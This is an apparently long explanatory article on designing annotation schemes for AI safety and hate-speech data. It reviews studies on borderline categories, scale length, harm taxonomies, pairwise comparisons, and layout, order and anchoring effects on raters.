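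"Offensive but not hate speech" is a category of content, not a way for raters to record doubt. Davidson and colleagues defined hate speech as language that expresses hatred toward a targeted group or is meant to humiliate or insult its members, and told raters that an offensive word alone was not enough. The middle category was so large, at 76%, because the team had searched for tweets containing words from a list of hate-speech terms, and most of the results were merely crude. That share is therefore a poor guide to how common such tweets are in general.

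The team kept this class separate so that its classifier would not treat everyone who swears as a hate speaker. This largely worked, and the classifier labeled only about 5% of the offensive tweets as hate speech. But it misclassified almost 40% of the hate speech, mostly by giving it a milder label.

Although the scheme defined the middle category by content, raters still applied their own standards. They tended to treat racist and homophobic slurs as hateful and sexist ones as merely offensive. Some also seem to have read carelessly. One tweet that called for a boycott of a sports team over its racist name was labeled hate speech, apparently because it contained the name. The scheme also had no "unsure" option, so some of the "offensive" labels may come from raters who couldn't decide.

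### Asking for a view or applying a rule

Whether it matters that raters use their own standards depends on what the labels are for. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive annotation, in which raters give their own views, from prescriptive annotation, in which they apply a written rule. Röttger and colleagues judge that Davidson and colleagues' scheme does not clearly fit either approach. It gave raters a definition, but one that relied on subjective criteria such as what the writer seemed to intend.

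Röttger and colleagues tested the difference with 60 raters in the UK, randomly assigned to three groups of 20. All labeled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not hateful. The tweets came from Davidson and colleagues' data and were deliberately hard, since the original raters had disagreed about every one.

| Group | Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
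| Prescriptive | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control | Same as the prescriptive group | A short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. The descriptive group's two figures imply that chance alone would have given about 67% agreement, so the observed 74% is only about 7 percentage points above chance.

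The control group is the most useful one for anyone writing a definition. Its raters were told to apply a definition with two conditions, that the post be abusive and that it target a protected group. They agreed with each other no more than raters who gave their own opinions, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which posts they disagreed on. Detailed guidelines did raise agreement. A one-line definition of "borderline" would probably help just as little as the control group's definition, although the experiment had no middle category and concerned tweets, not chatbots. High agreement shows only that raters applied the guidelines in the same way, and the guidelines could still be poor.

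The prescriptive approach suits a company with a safety policy, because the company needs a guard that applies that policy. Disagreement between raters is then useful, because it means a rater has made a mistake or the guidelines need work. Outsiders can also read the rules and object to them. But guidelines take a lot of effort to write and learn. Facebook's were 300 pages long when a whistleblower shared them in 2021. Guidelines also never cover everything, and someone has to decide whose beliefs they will reflect.

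Descriptive annotation shows whose views differ, and about what. Röttger and colleagues cite a study of eight countries in which people everywhere saw support for mass murder as very harmful, while views on sexually explicit language varied widely. This information is useful to a developer with users in all eight countries. However, a representative picture takes dozens or even hundreds of raters per item, a sincere difference of opinion looks just like a mistake, and taking a majority vote discards the range of views the team set out to collect.

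The choice can change many labels. *SimBench* (2025), which tests how well language models imitate human answers, gives the overall question for the larger DICES dataset as "do you perceive it to be unsafe overall", which asks for the rater's own view. In the smaller dataset, Aroyo and colleagues compared the majority of raters with in-house experts, who also write the guidelines for safety raters. The two disagreed on 34% of conversations. In 30% the expert said unsafe and the majority said safe, and in 4% the reverse. The team had chosen many of the conversations because they already had an unsafe label, so ordinary traffic would probably produce less disagreement.

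### What the category should record

In a descriptive scheme, a borderline label should record the rater's own view that a response is somewhat harmful. Raters don't have to predict whether other people would disagree, because the spread of ratings shows disagreement. If 100 people rate a joke and half call it harmful, the team knows the joke is contested even if nobody chose the middle category. With the usual three raters, a two-to-one split is much weaker evidence that a response is contested.

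In a prescriptive scheme, a borderline label should record that the policy itself places the item between safe and unsafe. For example, the policy might class mild insults as minor violations. It might also say that some content is harmful only in certain contexts, as the Qwen team's definition of "controversial" does. Such context-dependent content is better recorded separately from minor violations, because a minor insult is minor in every product.

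Raters can be told to label an item "borderline" only if an expert with the full conversation and a complete policy would still call it borderline. Neither a rater's doubt nor a gap in the policy makes an item borderline. A gap should go to whoever maintains the policy, and once they have made a ruling, the item can have an ordinary label.

### Replacing one definition with two questions

Under the Aegis instructions, raters choose "Needs Caution" if they aren't sure whether the text is toxic or don't have enough context to tell. A prescriptive scheme could replace this instruction with separate questions about severity and confidence.

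1. How harmful is this text under the policy?
   - Not harmful: it breaks no rule.
   - Somewhat harmful: it breaks only rules that the policy marks as minor.
   - Seriously harmful: it breaks any other rule.
   - I can't judge.

2. How sure are you of that answer? If you are unsure or can't judge, choose the main reason.
   - Part of the conversation, or some other information, is missing.
   - I don't know enough about the subject or the language.
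   - The policy doesn't cover this, or its rules conflict.
   - The answer depends on the product or its users.
   - Something else (please explain).

A rater would now label the joke about the haircut "somewhat harmful" and be sure of it. The rater would label the line about wanting to hurt someone "can't judge" because part of the conversation is missing. A rater who doesn't know enough chemistry to be sure might label a textbook explanation of cyanide "not harmful," and a chemist could then confirm it. For the German prompt, the rater would give a reason, so the team would know whether to send it to a translator.

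The severity question keeps "can't judge" as an option so that raters don't have to guess. A rater who leans one way can still say so and mark the answer as unsure, and the team can decide later whether to use that answer. A descriptive scheme would use "How harmful do you find this text?" as the severity question and omit the reason about the policy.

Raters who are sure of a label could also name the rule they applied. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes having raters report both the label and the guidelines behind it, because annotation projects normally lose the connection between the two. Its review of earlier work found only one project that required this, a study of antisemitism. A team that rewrites one rule can use these records to find the items that depended on it, without relabeling everything.

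The extra questions may not take much time. DICES raters took a median of 120 seconds per conversation to answer every question, including the 16 on safety. Asking raters for a reason only when they are unsure would reduce the time further.

None of these studies compared a pair of questions like this with a single borderline label on safety data. The expected benefit is an inference from the ways single labels have become impossible to interpret. The reasons raters give could also be unreliable, since some raters may blame the policy when the gap is in their own knowledge. Policy experts can check a sample of those answers. If they find a rule that plainly applies, the rater either missed it or didn't understand it.

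## Choosing how many categories to use

A team has to decide separately how many levels of severity and how many types of harm to use. A severity question with the answers "not harmful", "somewhat harmful" and "seriously harmful" has three levels, but it could have two or ten. Levels are ordered and each text has only one, so engineers can merge neighboring levels later if raters confuse them. Types have no order, and one text can belong to several, such as a threat that is also hate speech.

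### What a coarse scale loses

Imagine that every text has a true severity, X, which follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that raters perceive it perfectly. A scheme with two options splits the texts into equal halves, which we can score as −1 and +1. This score, Y, also has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so its correlation with X is simply the average of X times Y. Since Y always has the same sign as X, that product is the absolute value of X, and its average is

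E|X| = √(2/π) ≈ 0.80

With three equal groups, scored −1, 0 and +1, the boundaries fall at −0.43 and 0.43. The average of X times Y is 0.727, and dividing by the standard deviation of Y (√(2/3), or 0.816) gives 0.89. The same method works for more groups.

| Number of equal groups | Correlation with true severity, perfect raters | Same, with rater error as large as the true differences |
|---|---|---|
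| 2 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| 7 | 0.96 | 0.68 |

The third option raises a label's correlation with severity far more than any later one. The gain can be even larger when the groups are unequal, as they usually are in safety data. If only the most severe 10% of texts count as unsafe, a two-option label has a correlation of 0.58 with severity. Giving the next 10% a separate borderline label raises this to 0.71.

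The last column of the table allows for rater error. If raters perceive the true severity plus a random error with standard deviation σ, every correlation in the middle column is divided by √(1 + σ²). With σ = 1, adding a third option raises the correlation by 0.07 instead of 0.09, and no number of options can raise it above 0.71.

Rater error makes extra options less useful, but they become harmful only if having more options causes raters to make more errors. A small increase is enough. If raters start out perfect, introducing an error of about half a standard deviation cancels the gain from going from two options to three, and an error of less than a fifth of a standard deviation cancels the gain from going from five to seven.

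In *Don't Let Your Likert Scales Grow Up To Be Visual Analog Scales*, Sun, Schmidt and Henry (2025) simulated how the number of response options affects accuracy. When error stayed the same regardless of the number of options, accuracy improved quickly up to about four to six options and levelled off somewhere between five and ten. When error grew with the number of options, accuracy peaked at seven options if error grew slowly, five if it grew moderately and four if it grew fast. These growth rates were assumptions, so a labeling team can't tell from the simulations which number applies to its raters. Averaging three questions improved accuracy without changing the best number of options. The nearest equivalent in labeling would be averaging several raters, which may be a better use of money than a finer scale.

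### Conflicting results from surveys

Preston and Colman (2000), in *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*, asked 149 people, mostly students at the University of Leicester, to rate a shop or restaurant they had visited. Each person rated the same five aspects of the service on 11 different scales, and most repeated the ratings one to three weeks later. They measured validity as the correlation with an overall rating of the place.

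| Options | Reliability on retest | Validity | "Quick to use" (0–100) | "Allowed you to express your feelings adequately" (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 87 | 18 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 87 | 40 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 85 | 64 |
| 7 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 84 | 69 |
| 9 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 82 | 73 |
| 11 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 78 | 73 |
| 101 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 71 | 79 |

Preston and Colman recommend seven, nine or ten options. Their evidence against short scales is weaker than this recommendation suggests, because none of the differences in validity were statistically significant. The clearest result is that people disliked having only two options, which might matter for raters who use a scale all day.

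Duane Alwin reached nearly the opposite conclusion about seven options. *Middle alternatives revisited* describes how Alwin estimated the reliability of large pools of survey questions and found that seven-point scales were the least reliable. Four- and five-point scales were about equally reliable. Three-point scales were significantly less reliable than two-point scales, which Alwin attributed to uncertainty about what the middle option meant.

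Revilla, Saris and Krosnick (2009), in *Choosing the Number of Categories in Agree-Disagree Scales*, also found evidence against using seven options. They used data from the European Social Survey, with more than 45,000 respondents in 23 countries. People answered questions on topics such as immigration twice, about an hour apart, and were randomly assigned a scale the second time. The researchers estimated the quality of each scale, meaning the share of the variation in answers that comes from the opinion being measured. Quality averaged 0.53 for five options, 0.39 for seven and 0.38 for 11.

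Simms and colleagues (2019) tested personality questionnaires with two to 11 response options, and with a continuous scale. *How continuous is continuous enough?* (Yang, Sung and Chou, 2026) reports that reliability in that study rose up to seven options and then stopped improving. But *A large-scale, gamified online assessment of first impressions* cites the same study as evidence that two-option personality items are as valid as items with more options.

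Yang and colleagues also asked 3,434 Taiwanese school students to rate their interest in different kinds of work. For interest in hands-on work, reliability rose from 0.63 with five options to 0.73 with seven, 0.77 with nine and 0.84 with a continuous line. Across all six kinds of interest, the gains slowed sharply after seven or eight options, but the continuous line was still the most reliable.

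### Why the results conflict

Much of the conflict comes from what the researchers measured. Reliability is the consistency of people's answers, but people can be consistent for the wrong reasons. Someone who avoids the ends of every scale will do so again next week, and this habit can affect answers more on a long scale. In the European data, reliability was the same for five and seven options (0.72), while validity dropped from 0.75 to 0.56. Revilla and colleagues calculate the effect on two opinions with a true correlation of 0.40. On a five-point scale, the observed correlation would be 0.39, of which 0.18 comes from how people use the scale. On a seven-point scale, it would be 0.48, of which 0.32 comes from scale use. The longer scale makes the answers look more closely related even though it measures the opinions less well.

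The right number of categories also depends on the type of question. Someone who thinks immigration is extremely bad for the economy might disagree with the statement "Immigration is bad for the economy" because it is too mild, and so give the same answer as someone who thinks immigration is good. Adding more degrees of disagreement doesn't distinguish the two views. Revilla and colleagues expect more options to help when a question asks directly how good or bad something is.

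The scales in the European experiments also differed in their labels. Every option on the five-point scales had a verbal label, while the seven- and 11-point scales had labels only at the ends. Using an earlier estimate of the effect of labels, Revilla and colleagues calculate that a fully labeled seven-point scale would have a quality of 0.42, still well below 0.53. They concede that labeling might account for the whole difference. But labeling every option gets awkward on a long scale. The longest scales used by Simms and colleagues, whose labels *Response Options* reproduces, include "disagree", "mostly disagree" and "slightly disagree". It would be at least as hard to write definitions that separate "mostly harmful" from "harmful".

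A questionnaire that adds up many answers can use a coarse scale with little loss of reliability. In simulations by Yang and colleagues with 200 people, going from three options to a continuous line raised the reliability of an 11-question test from 0.81 to 0.86, but that of a 61-question test only from 0.97 to 0.98. This may partly explain why two options can work for personality questionnaires, which typically combine several items.

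The differences between surveys and safety labeling argue both for and against a longer scale. A safety label usually rests on one to three ratings, so averaging does little to make up for a coarse scale. But if one rater habitually scores everything a level higher than another, a survey may count that as a reliable difference between two people, whereas it is an error in a safety dataset, which is meant to measure texts. High reliability in a survey is therefore weak evidence for giving safety raters a long scale. Three to five levels with written definitions seems a sensible range, and a team that wants seven or more should have evidence that its own raters can use them.

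### Graded severity in safety data

Several safety datasets use more labels than just safe and unsafe. PKU-SafeRLHF, from Peking University, grades harmful answers as minor, moderate or severe, and BingoGuard, from Salesforce, defines severity levels separately for each harmful topic. Separate definitions make sense because a severe case of fraud has little in common with a severe case of self-harm, but they also give raters more to learn.

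*SafeAtlas-VL* is much larger, with 1.5 million training examples, and applies its five levels to images, requests and responses. For requests and responses, the levels record agreement among its three guard models. One guard has three possible verdicts and the other two have two each, which makes 12 combinations. The researchers sorted these into "safe core", "safe leaning disputed", "boundary uncertain", "unsafe leaning disputed" and "unsafe core". They checked the order against two existing datasets, where the share of unsafe items rose from each level to the next.

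A high level therefore doesn't necessarily mean severe harm. Requests for help with shoplifting and with a bombing would both be "unsafe core" if all the guards flagged them, though a bombing is far worse.

The team's largest guard, with 8 billion parameters, matched the level assigned by the dataset's own labeling procedure for 71.5% of test items and came within one level for 96.6%. The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because a guard that always chose the middle of the five levels would come within one level 60% of the time if the levels were equally common. When five people assigned levels to 600 items, their most common answer matched the dataset's label only 52.5% of the time, but matched the guard's prediction 59.8% of the time. Perhaps the guard had smoothed out some of the inconsistencies in the labels it learned from.

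Can people tell neighboring levels apart? In another check, three people compared pairs of items and chose the riskier one or called a tie.

| Distance between the two items | Expected item chosen | Tie | Other item chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| One level | 61.8% | 22.4% | 15.8% |
| Two or more levels | 80.2% | 14.0% | 5.8% |

People could usually see a difference of two levels, but for neighboring levels they missed the expected difference in almost four cases out of ten. The guard also gives each item a risk score from 0 to 100, where one level equals 25 points. People agreed with the guard's order only 34.4% of the time for pairs less than 5 points apart, 52.5% for pairs 5 to 15 points apart, and 86.8% for pairs 15 to 30 points apart. A 101-point severity scale would require annotators to make distinctions that people can't make.

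This is still an imperfect test of severity levels, because people judged risk while the labels recorded disagreement between guards. A scheme with a good written definition for each level might do better. Röttger and colleagues greatly improved agreement on a two-option question by giving raters detailed guidelines, and similar guidelines could plausibly do the same for a question with four options.

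Levels that people often can't tell apart, such as "leaning unsafe" and "uncertain", can still be useful for training. SafeAtlas trained guards of three sizes on either two-level or five-level labels and tested them on 11 ordinary safe-or-unsafe tasks. Of the changes it tried, switching to five levels brought the largest improvement, so guards can apparently learn something from the extra levels. Five-level labels from human raters might not bring the same benefit, though, since the extra levels in this dataset required no effort from raters.

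### How many types of harm to list

A short list of harm types can leave some harms without a category, whereas even a short severity scale covers the whole range. If malware isn't on the list, a rater will force it into "criminal planning", put it under "other" or overlook it. A longer list avoids this, but raters need more time to learn it and each type has fewer examples.

NVIDIA's Aegis 2.0 project compared two category lists directly, although it varied the list shown to a classifier, not the one shown to raters. Ghosh and colleagues trained the same model twice on the same examples with the same safe and unsafe labels. One version's instructions listed 12 core types of harm, with everything else under "Other". The other version's list added the nine types drawn from raters' "Other" answers. The figures are F1 scores, averaged over three training runs.

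| Test | Core list | Longer list |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation, prompts | 0.789 | 0.759 |
| WildGuard, prompts | 0.816 | 0.833 |
| WildGuard, responses | 0.753 | 0.771 |
| XSTest, responses | 0.789 | 0.847 |
| Average | 0.787 | 0.803 |

Ghosh and colleagues attribute the improvement to the many specific risks in WildGuard's data, such as phishing and malware, that the core list lacks. The results partly fit this explanation. The longer list did better on both WildGuard tests and worse on OpenAI's, where the harms are broad, such as hate, violence and sexual content, and the core list already covers them. But the largest gain by far was on XSTest, a test for excessive caution, which they don't mention in their explanation. Without XSTest, the averages are nearly the same, at 0.786 and 0.788.

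The advantage also disappeared when the team added 5,200 examples of a model declining harmful requests to the training data. The core list then averaged 0.813 and the longer list 0.808. So a longer list can help a classifier separate safe from unsafe, but the effect is small and depends on the rest of the training data. Longer descriptions didn't reliably help either. A model given a detailed description of each core type scored 0.793 without the extra examples and 0.812 with them, and each pass through the training data took an hour instead of 12 minutes. Ghosh and colleagues suspect that the names of the harms already gave the model enough information.

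Human raters may well need those descriptions, so the best list for a classifier isn't necessarily the best list for them. Aegis avoided this problem by creating the finer types only after raters had labeled the data. But the new types were rare in the data, and they would not include harms that raters had filed under a core type.

Fine distinctions between types can also be hard to score. Ghosh and colleagues grouped overlapping types into broader themes before checking whether their guard had identified the right harm, because profane text may also count as hate speech or violence. On OpenAI's test, the guard identified the right theme about 92% of the time. A team that plans to group its types this way may not need raters to separate them. A good reason to keep two types apart is that the product treats them differently, for example by showing a helpline for self-harm and blocking malware.

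### Comparing texts instead of rating them

If raters struggle to place texts on a scale, a team can show them two at a time and ask which is more harmful. A strict rater and a lenient one may assign different severity levels to an explanation of cyanide but still agree that a recipe for poisoning someone is worse. Comparisons therefore avoid the effects of raters' scale-use habits, which lowered the quality of the longer scales in the European survey.

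To turn comparisons into scores, researchers often use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each text a score s and assumes that

P(A is judged more harmful than B) = 1 / (1 + exp(s_B − s_A))

If two texts have the same score, each has a 50% chance of being judged worse. In the SafeAtlas comparisons, when people did choose between items from neighboring levels, they picked the expected one about 80% of the time, which corresponds to a score difference of about 1.4. For items two or more levels apart, they picked the expected one 93% of the time, a difference of about 2.6. These are rough averages, but they show how comparisons can measure the distance between levels, which researchers using a rating scale have to assume.

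However, each comparison gives less information than a rating. A choice between two texts provides at most one bit, while a choice among five levels can provide up to 2.3. A thousand texts form 499,500 possible pairs, and sorting them efficiently would take about 9,000 comparisons even if raters never made a mistake. Rating each text three times would take 3,000 judgments.

Comparisons also don't show where the line between safe and unsafe falls. Raters can pick the ruder of two harmless jokes, or the more useful of two bomb recipes, without saying whether a model should produce either one. *SafeAtlas-VL* notes that the responses in SPA-VL, an earlier dataset of about 100,000 preference pairs, have no absolute safety labels. Someone training a guard on those pairs would need another source of labels to set the threshold. BeaverTails-V, which *SafeAtlas-VL* also describes, includes both preferences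 and a three-level safety rating.

Comparing different types of harm is harder still, so comparisons work best within one type. To decide whether a phishing email is worse than a racist joke, for example, raters have to weigh financial loss against insult, and a policy may not help them.

A team could therefore rate everything on a short scale and use comparisons only for texts near the boundary. Experts would first decide which side of the boundary a few reference texts fall on, and raters would then judge whether each new text is more or less harmful than those. A rater might compare the cyanide question with a toxicology exam question, which the policy allows, and a request for an undetectable dose, which the policy forbids.

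## Layout, order and anchoring

Two teams can use the same definitions and answer options and still collect different labels. One team may ask two questions on a single screen while the other splits them up, or one may show mild items straight after shocking ones. Raters also take cues from the numbers on a scale and from labels that a model suggests.

### Five layouts for two questions

Kern and colleagues report the main experiment on layout in *Annotation Sensitivity*. In late 2022 they hired 917 Americans through the crowdworking site Prolific to judge whether tweets contained hate speech and whether they contained offensive language. The team took 3,000 tweets from Davidson and colleagues' collection and deliberately included many that the original raters had disagreed on. Everyone read the same definitions, and the team randomly assigned each rater to one of five layouts.

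In the simplest layout, one screen showed the tweet with the options "hate speech", "offensive language" and "neither", and raters could tick both of the first two. Two layouts asked about hate speech and offensive language on consecutive screens, one in each order. In the remaining two, raters answered one question for a batch of up to 50 tweets, then went through the batch again to answer the other. Every tweet got three ratings in each layout. The table shows the share of yes ratings and the scores of classifiers trained on each layout's labels.

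| Layout | Hate speech | Offensive language | Classifier score, hate speech | Classifier score, offensive language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One screen | 26.8% | 51.6% | 0.690 | 0.772 |
| Two screens, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% | 0.704 | 0.792 |
| Two screens, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% | 0.681 | 0.802 |
| Two passes, hate speech first | 33.5% | 54.4% | 0.701 | 0.797 |
| Two passes, offensive language first | 31.8% | 59.0% | 0.696 | 0.794 |

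A team that switched from one screen to two passes, with hate speech first, would get a quarter more hate speech labels for the same tweets. The smaller differences are less certain. Kern and colleagues report that the difference between 29.6% and 28.2% is statistically significant, but by a rough calculation that assumes independent ratings, it is only about two standard errors.

They suggest two reasons why the single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds. Some raters may have been satisficing, ticking one label and moving on without considering the other, or seeing the labels side by side may have made raters focus on the difference between them. The experiment can't separate these explanations, partly because the hate speech button always came first. In the two-pass layouts, raters applied each label less often when it came in the second pass, which is consistent with boredom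 or tiredness.

*Annotation Sensitivity* summarizes an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers in which layout had the opposite effect. A single screen produced the most offensive-language labels (40.0%, against 35.4% and 33.8% with separate screens), so it would be risky to draw a general rule about screens from either experiment.

Kern and colleagues also compared the majority labels each tweet received in the different layouts. Krippendorff's alpha, which is interpreted like Fleiss' kappa, ranged from 0.63 to 0.74 for offensive language and from 0.48 to 0.60 for hate speech. Layout does not explain all of that disagreement, because each layout had its own raters and one person can easily change a majority of three. The experiment did not run any layout twice with different raters, which would have shown how much disagreement to expect from a change of raters alone.

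### The effect on classifiers

For each layout, the team trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, on the labels for 2,250 tweets, tested it on the other 750, and averaged the results over ten training runs. The table reports balanced accuracy, which is the average of recall and the share of tweets outside the target class that the classifier correctly leaves unflagged. Random guessing scores 0.5. The test labels for these scores combined labels from all five layouts.

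The differences are small, at 0.030 between the best and worst layouts for offensive language and 0.023 for hate speech. Kern and colleagues found that classifiers did no better on test labels from the layout used for their training labels than on test labels from other layouts. The layout of the test labels did affect scores. Offensive-language classifiers did worse on labels from the second of two passes than on labels from the first, so the same classifier can score higher or lower depending on the benchmark's layout.

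The classifiers agreed with each other more than the labels had, probably because training averages out some of the quirks of individual raters. For hate speech, alpha between classifiers from different layouts was 0.75 to 0.84. For offensive language, it was 0.86 to 0.90 among classifiers from four of the layouts, but only 0.68 to 0.75 between those and the single-screen classifier. This difference barely shows in average scores, but it is the experiment's best evidence that layout can change what a classifier learns.

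BERT has about 110 million parameters, while current guard models often have billions. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven newer language models label the same 3,000 tweets. The models' labels also changed with the layout, but asking both questions together raised their share of offensive-language labels by about 2.7 percentage points, whereas it had lowered the human share by about 6. The team left training classifiers on these labels to future work. The finding about labels has therefore been partly replicated, but the finding about classifiers is still based on old models.

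Separate screens would address both of the problems that Kern and colleagues suspect in the single screen. But they double the number of screens, from 50 to 100 in this experiment, and nobody knows whether the labels are more accurate, because the tweets have no agreed right answers. Kern and colleagues suggest using several layouts, especially for test sets, so that no single layout determines the result. That takes more work to set up, and it will make raters look less consistent, since some of their disagreement will come from the layouts.

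The tweets are closer to safety data than the opinion surveys are, because guard models cover hate speech. But a tweet is a single text, while safety raters often judge a prompt and a response together. If the questions about the prompt and the response share a screen, a rater who has just marked the cyanide prompt unsafe might not think enough about the response separately. Nobody has tested this with the five layouts.

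### The position of an item in a batch

Raters were less likely to label a tweet hateful or offensive when it appeared near the end of a batch. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024), in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, reanalyzed the ratings from the layout experiment and estimated that raters were about 2.8 percentage points less likely to call the fiftieth tweet hateful than the first, and 4.5 points less likely to call it offensive. The decline was significant in five of the ten combinations of label and layout, and none showed a significant increase.

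The evidence for this decline is weaker than the published standard errors suggest. They are the ones you get by treating all 44,550 ratings as independent, but each tweet supplied about 15 ratings, all at the same position. If the tweets near the start of the batches happened to be slightly nastier, every group of raters would show the same decline. A rough allowance for this, based on how well the layouts agreed, more than doubles the standard errors. The trend for offensive language is then about two standard errors from zero, and the one for hate speech is slightly less. Beck and colleagues mention that a fault in the randomization could have produced these trends.

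If the decline is real, it could have several causes. If the cyanide question comes right after a request for a bomb recipe, it may look harmless in comparison, which psychologists call a contrast effect. Or the rater may still be thinking about violence and read the question as more sinister, which is called assimilation. Fatigue depends on how much work the rater has done, whatever the previous item was. A tired rater may stop looking for the detail that makes a text harmful.

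The experiment can't separate these explanations because all raters saw the tweets in a given batch in the same order. If raters judged tweet 40 leniently, they may have been tired, tweet 39 may have been much worse, or tweet 40 may be mild. To separate these causes, researchers would have to show the same tweet early to some raters and late to others, and after different tweets. Beck and colleagues lean toward fatigue. Raters who saw one screen per tweet showed much the same decline as those who saw two, so if fatigue is the cause, it seems to depend more on the number of tweets than on the number of clicks.

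### The influence of the previous item

With reliable reference labels, researchers can measure the influence of the previous item even when the order is fixed. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, did this for several older datasets, using the model

rating = β₀ + β₁ × (same rater's previous rating) + β₂ × (reference rating) + error

The paper used the logistic version of this model for yes-or-no labels. If raters respond only to the item in front of them, β₁ is zero. A negative β₁ means raters tend to move away from their last answer, and a positive one means they tend to stay near it.

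β₁ was negative in one task and positive in another. When workers read about two events and said which came first, it was −0.57 among reasonably accurate workers, so the odds of giving a particular answer were about 43% lower if the worker had just given it. This could be contrast or the gambler's fallacy, where people expect answers to alternate more than they really do. When workers rated translations on a 100-point scale, β₁ was small for reliable workers (0.03) and much larger for those whose work the organizers had rejected (0.19). For reliable workers, it also shrank over a batch, from 0.044 in the first third to 0.015 in the last, so practice seems to help.

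Averaging more raters' scores doesn't remove order effects if all the raters see the items in the same order. A translation that followed a good one scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than one that followed a poor one. Averaging 15 workers' scores reduced the gap only to 0.12, because the same preceding translation had influenced all of them.

Mathur and colleagues recommend giving each rater a different random order, so that the influence of neighboring items varies from rater to rater and averages out. With the usual three ratings per item in safety work, though, averaging shrinks this random error only by a factor of √3, about 1.7. Shuffling also spreads the effects of fatigue evenly over the items but doesn't reduce the fatigue itself.

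Neighboring texts can still influence raters when the order is random. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025), raters scored texts from 0 (objective) to 100 (subjective). One rater said afterwards that a run of subjective texts had probably made them look for signs of objectivity and score the next text lower. This is one person's impression, but it describes a contrast effect.

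Random order has drawbacks. Teams that let a model choose the next items to label, based on which labels would improve it most, can't freely shuffle them. A specialist who would rather work through all the chemistry prompts together can't do so. Shuffling can also separate items that belong together. *MuSE-ing on the Impact of Utterance Ordering On Crowdsourced Emotion Annotations* (2019) reports that raters found speakers' emotions more positive when they rated utterances in context than when they rated the same utterances in random order. For chatbot conversations, it makes sense to shuffle whole conversations and keep the turns within each one in order.

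### Spotting tired raters

A tired rater may keep giving the same label. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) tracked three raters through successive batches and measured how many identical labels they gave in a row. The average run grew from about 1.4–1.5 labels in the training batch to 1.7–1.9 in the sixth and seventh batches. Long runs became more common mainly for two of the three raters, in the same batches where agreement fell fastest.

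Run length should be compared with a baseline, because it also depends on the mix of items. If three labels are equally common and come in random order, the average run is 1.5. If one label makes up 60% of the items and the other two 20% each, the average rises to 1.8, even for an attentive rater. A guard dataset of mostly safe prompts will therefore contain many long runs of "safe".

Hidden repeats are a more direct check. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), which studies a figure of speech in research papers, had two annotators each label 80 items twice without knowing it. One gave the same label both times on 61 items, and the other on 67. One annotator called 5.6% of examples from 2026 papers "annoying" in the first batch and 10.0% in the second. The rate was flat within each batch, and the batches were from different days, so the change looks more like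 a new standard than gradual tiredness. Repeats cost money without adding new items, and an annotator who recognizes one may copy the old answer.

### Cues from the scale

The scale itself can anchor answers. In 1985, Norbert Schwarz and colleagues asked Germans how much television they watched. When the answer options started at "up to half an hour" a day, 16% reported more than two and a half hours. When the options started at "up to two and a half hours", 38% did. People seem to assume the options cover the normal range and the middle is typical, and then place themselves by comparison.

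Numbers can also change how people interpret the words on a scale. In an experiment published in 1991, Schwarz and colleagues asked people how successful they had been in life, on an 11-point scale from "not at all successful" to "extremely successful". When the scale ran from 0 to 10, 34% chose a number from 0 to 5. When it ran from −5 to 5, only 13% chose a number in the equivalent range, −5 to 0. A negative number suggests failure, whereas 0 suggests an absence of success.

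Safety raters might respond the same way, although these experiments asked people about themselves. A list with one safe option and four degrees of harm may suggest most items are harmful. A scale from −2 to 2 may suggest that the bottom end is for actively helpful text, while "0" on a 0-to-4 scale just means harmless. Labeling the options with defined words and no numbers avoids some of this, at least on a short scale.

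In 2004, Roger Tourangeau, Mick Couper and Frederick Conrad used web surveys to test the idea that people read the middle option as typical. Their scale ran from "far too much" to "far too little", with "about the right amount" in the center. When they added "don't know" and "no opinion" at the end, with buttons identical to the rest, the middle of the list moved down to "too little", and answers to most questions shifted toward it. Separating the two extra options from the scale with a space or a line returned the visual middle to "about the right amount".

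Newer tests give less support to this. *Re-Examining the Middle Means Typical and the Left and Top Means First* (Höhne, Lenzner and colleagues, 2021) repeated the experiment in a laboratory with 131 people and tracked their eye movements. When the two middles differed, people looked longer at the visual one. But "too little" was also the most popular answer in every version, which may explain the longer looks, since people look at an option in order to choose it. The researchers found no significant shift of attention toward that side of the scale. In a web survey of 4,679 people in Germany, answers were also almost identical with and without a gap before "don't know", although the six options had no single visual middle.

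In the 2004 experiments, more people chose "it depends" when it was in the middle of the list than when it was at the top or bottom. Moving "borderline" to the end might reduce careless use of it, but an odd order makes the scale harder to read. Höhne and colleagues found that people looked at the options about seven more times when the order was badly scrambled. It seems better to keep the severity levels in order and put "I can't judge" below a gap. The gap has almost no drawback. People in the 2004 experiments chose such options more often when they were set apart, but that would be an improvement for raters who really can't judge.

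### Labels suggested by a model

To save time, many teams have a model suggest a label and ask a person to check it. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 crowdworkers marked themes, such as mistrust of vaccines, in quotes from community conversations. Some worked without suggestions, while others saw labels from a language model, either as text below the quote or already highlighted on the form. Five people labeled each quote, and a theme counted if at least three chose it.

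For the main set of 200 quotes, people who had not seen GPT-4's suggestions agreed with 40% of them by majority vote, compared with 81% to 87% among people who had seen them. The theme "basing decisions on data" went from four quotes to 19 when the suggestions appeared as text. Telling people that the suggestions came from an AI did not prevent the effect.

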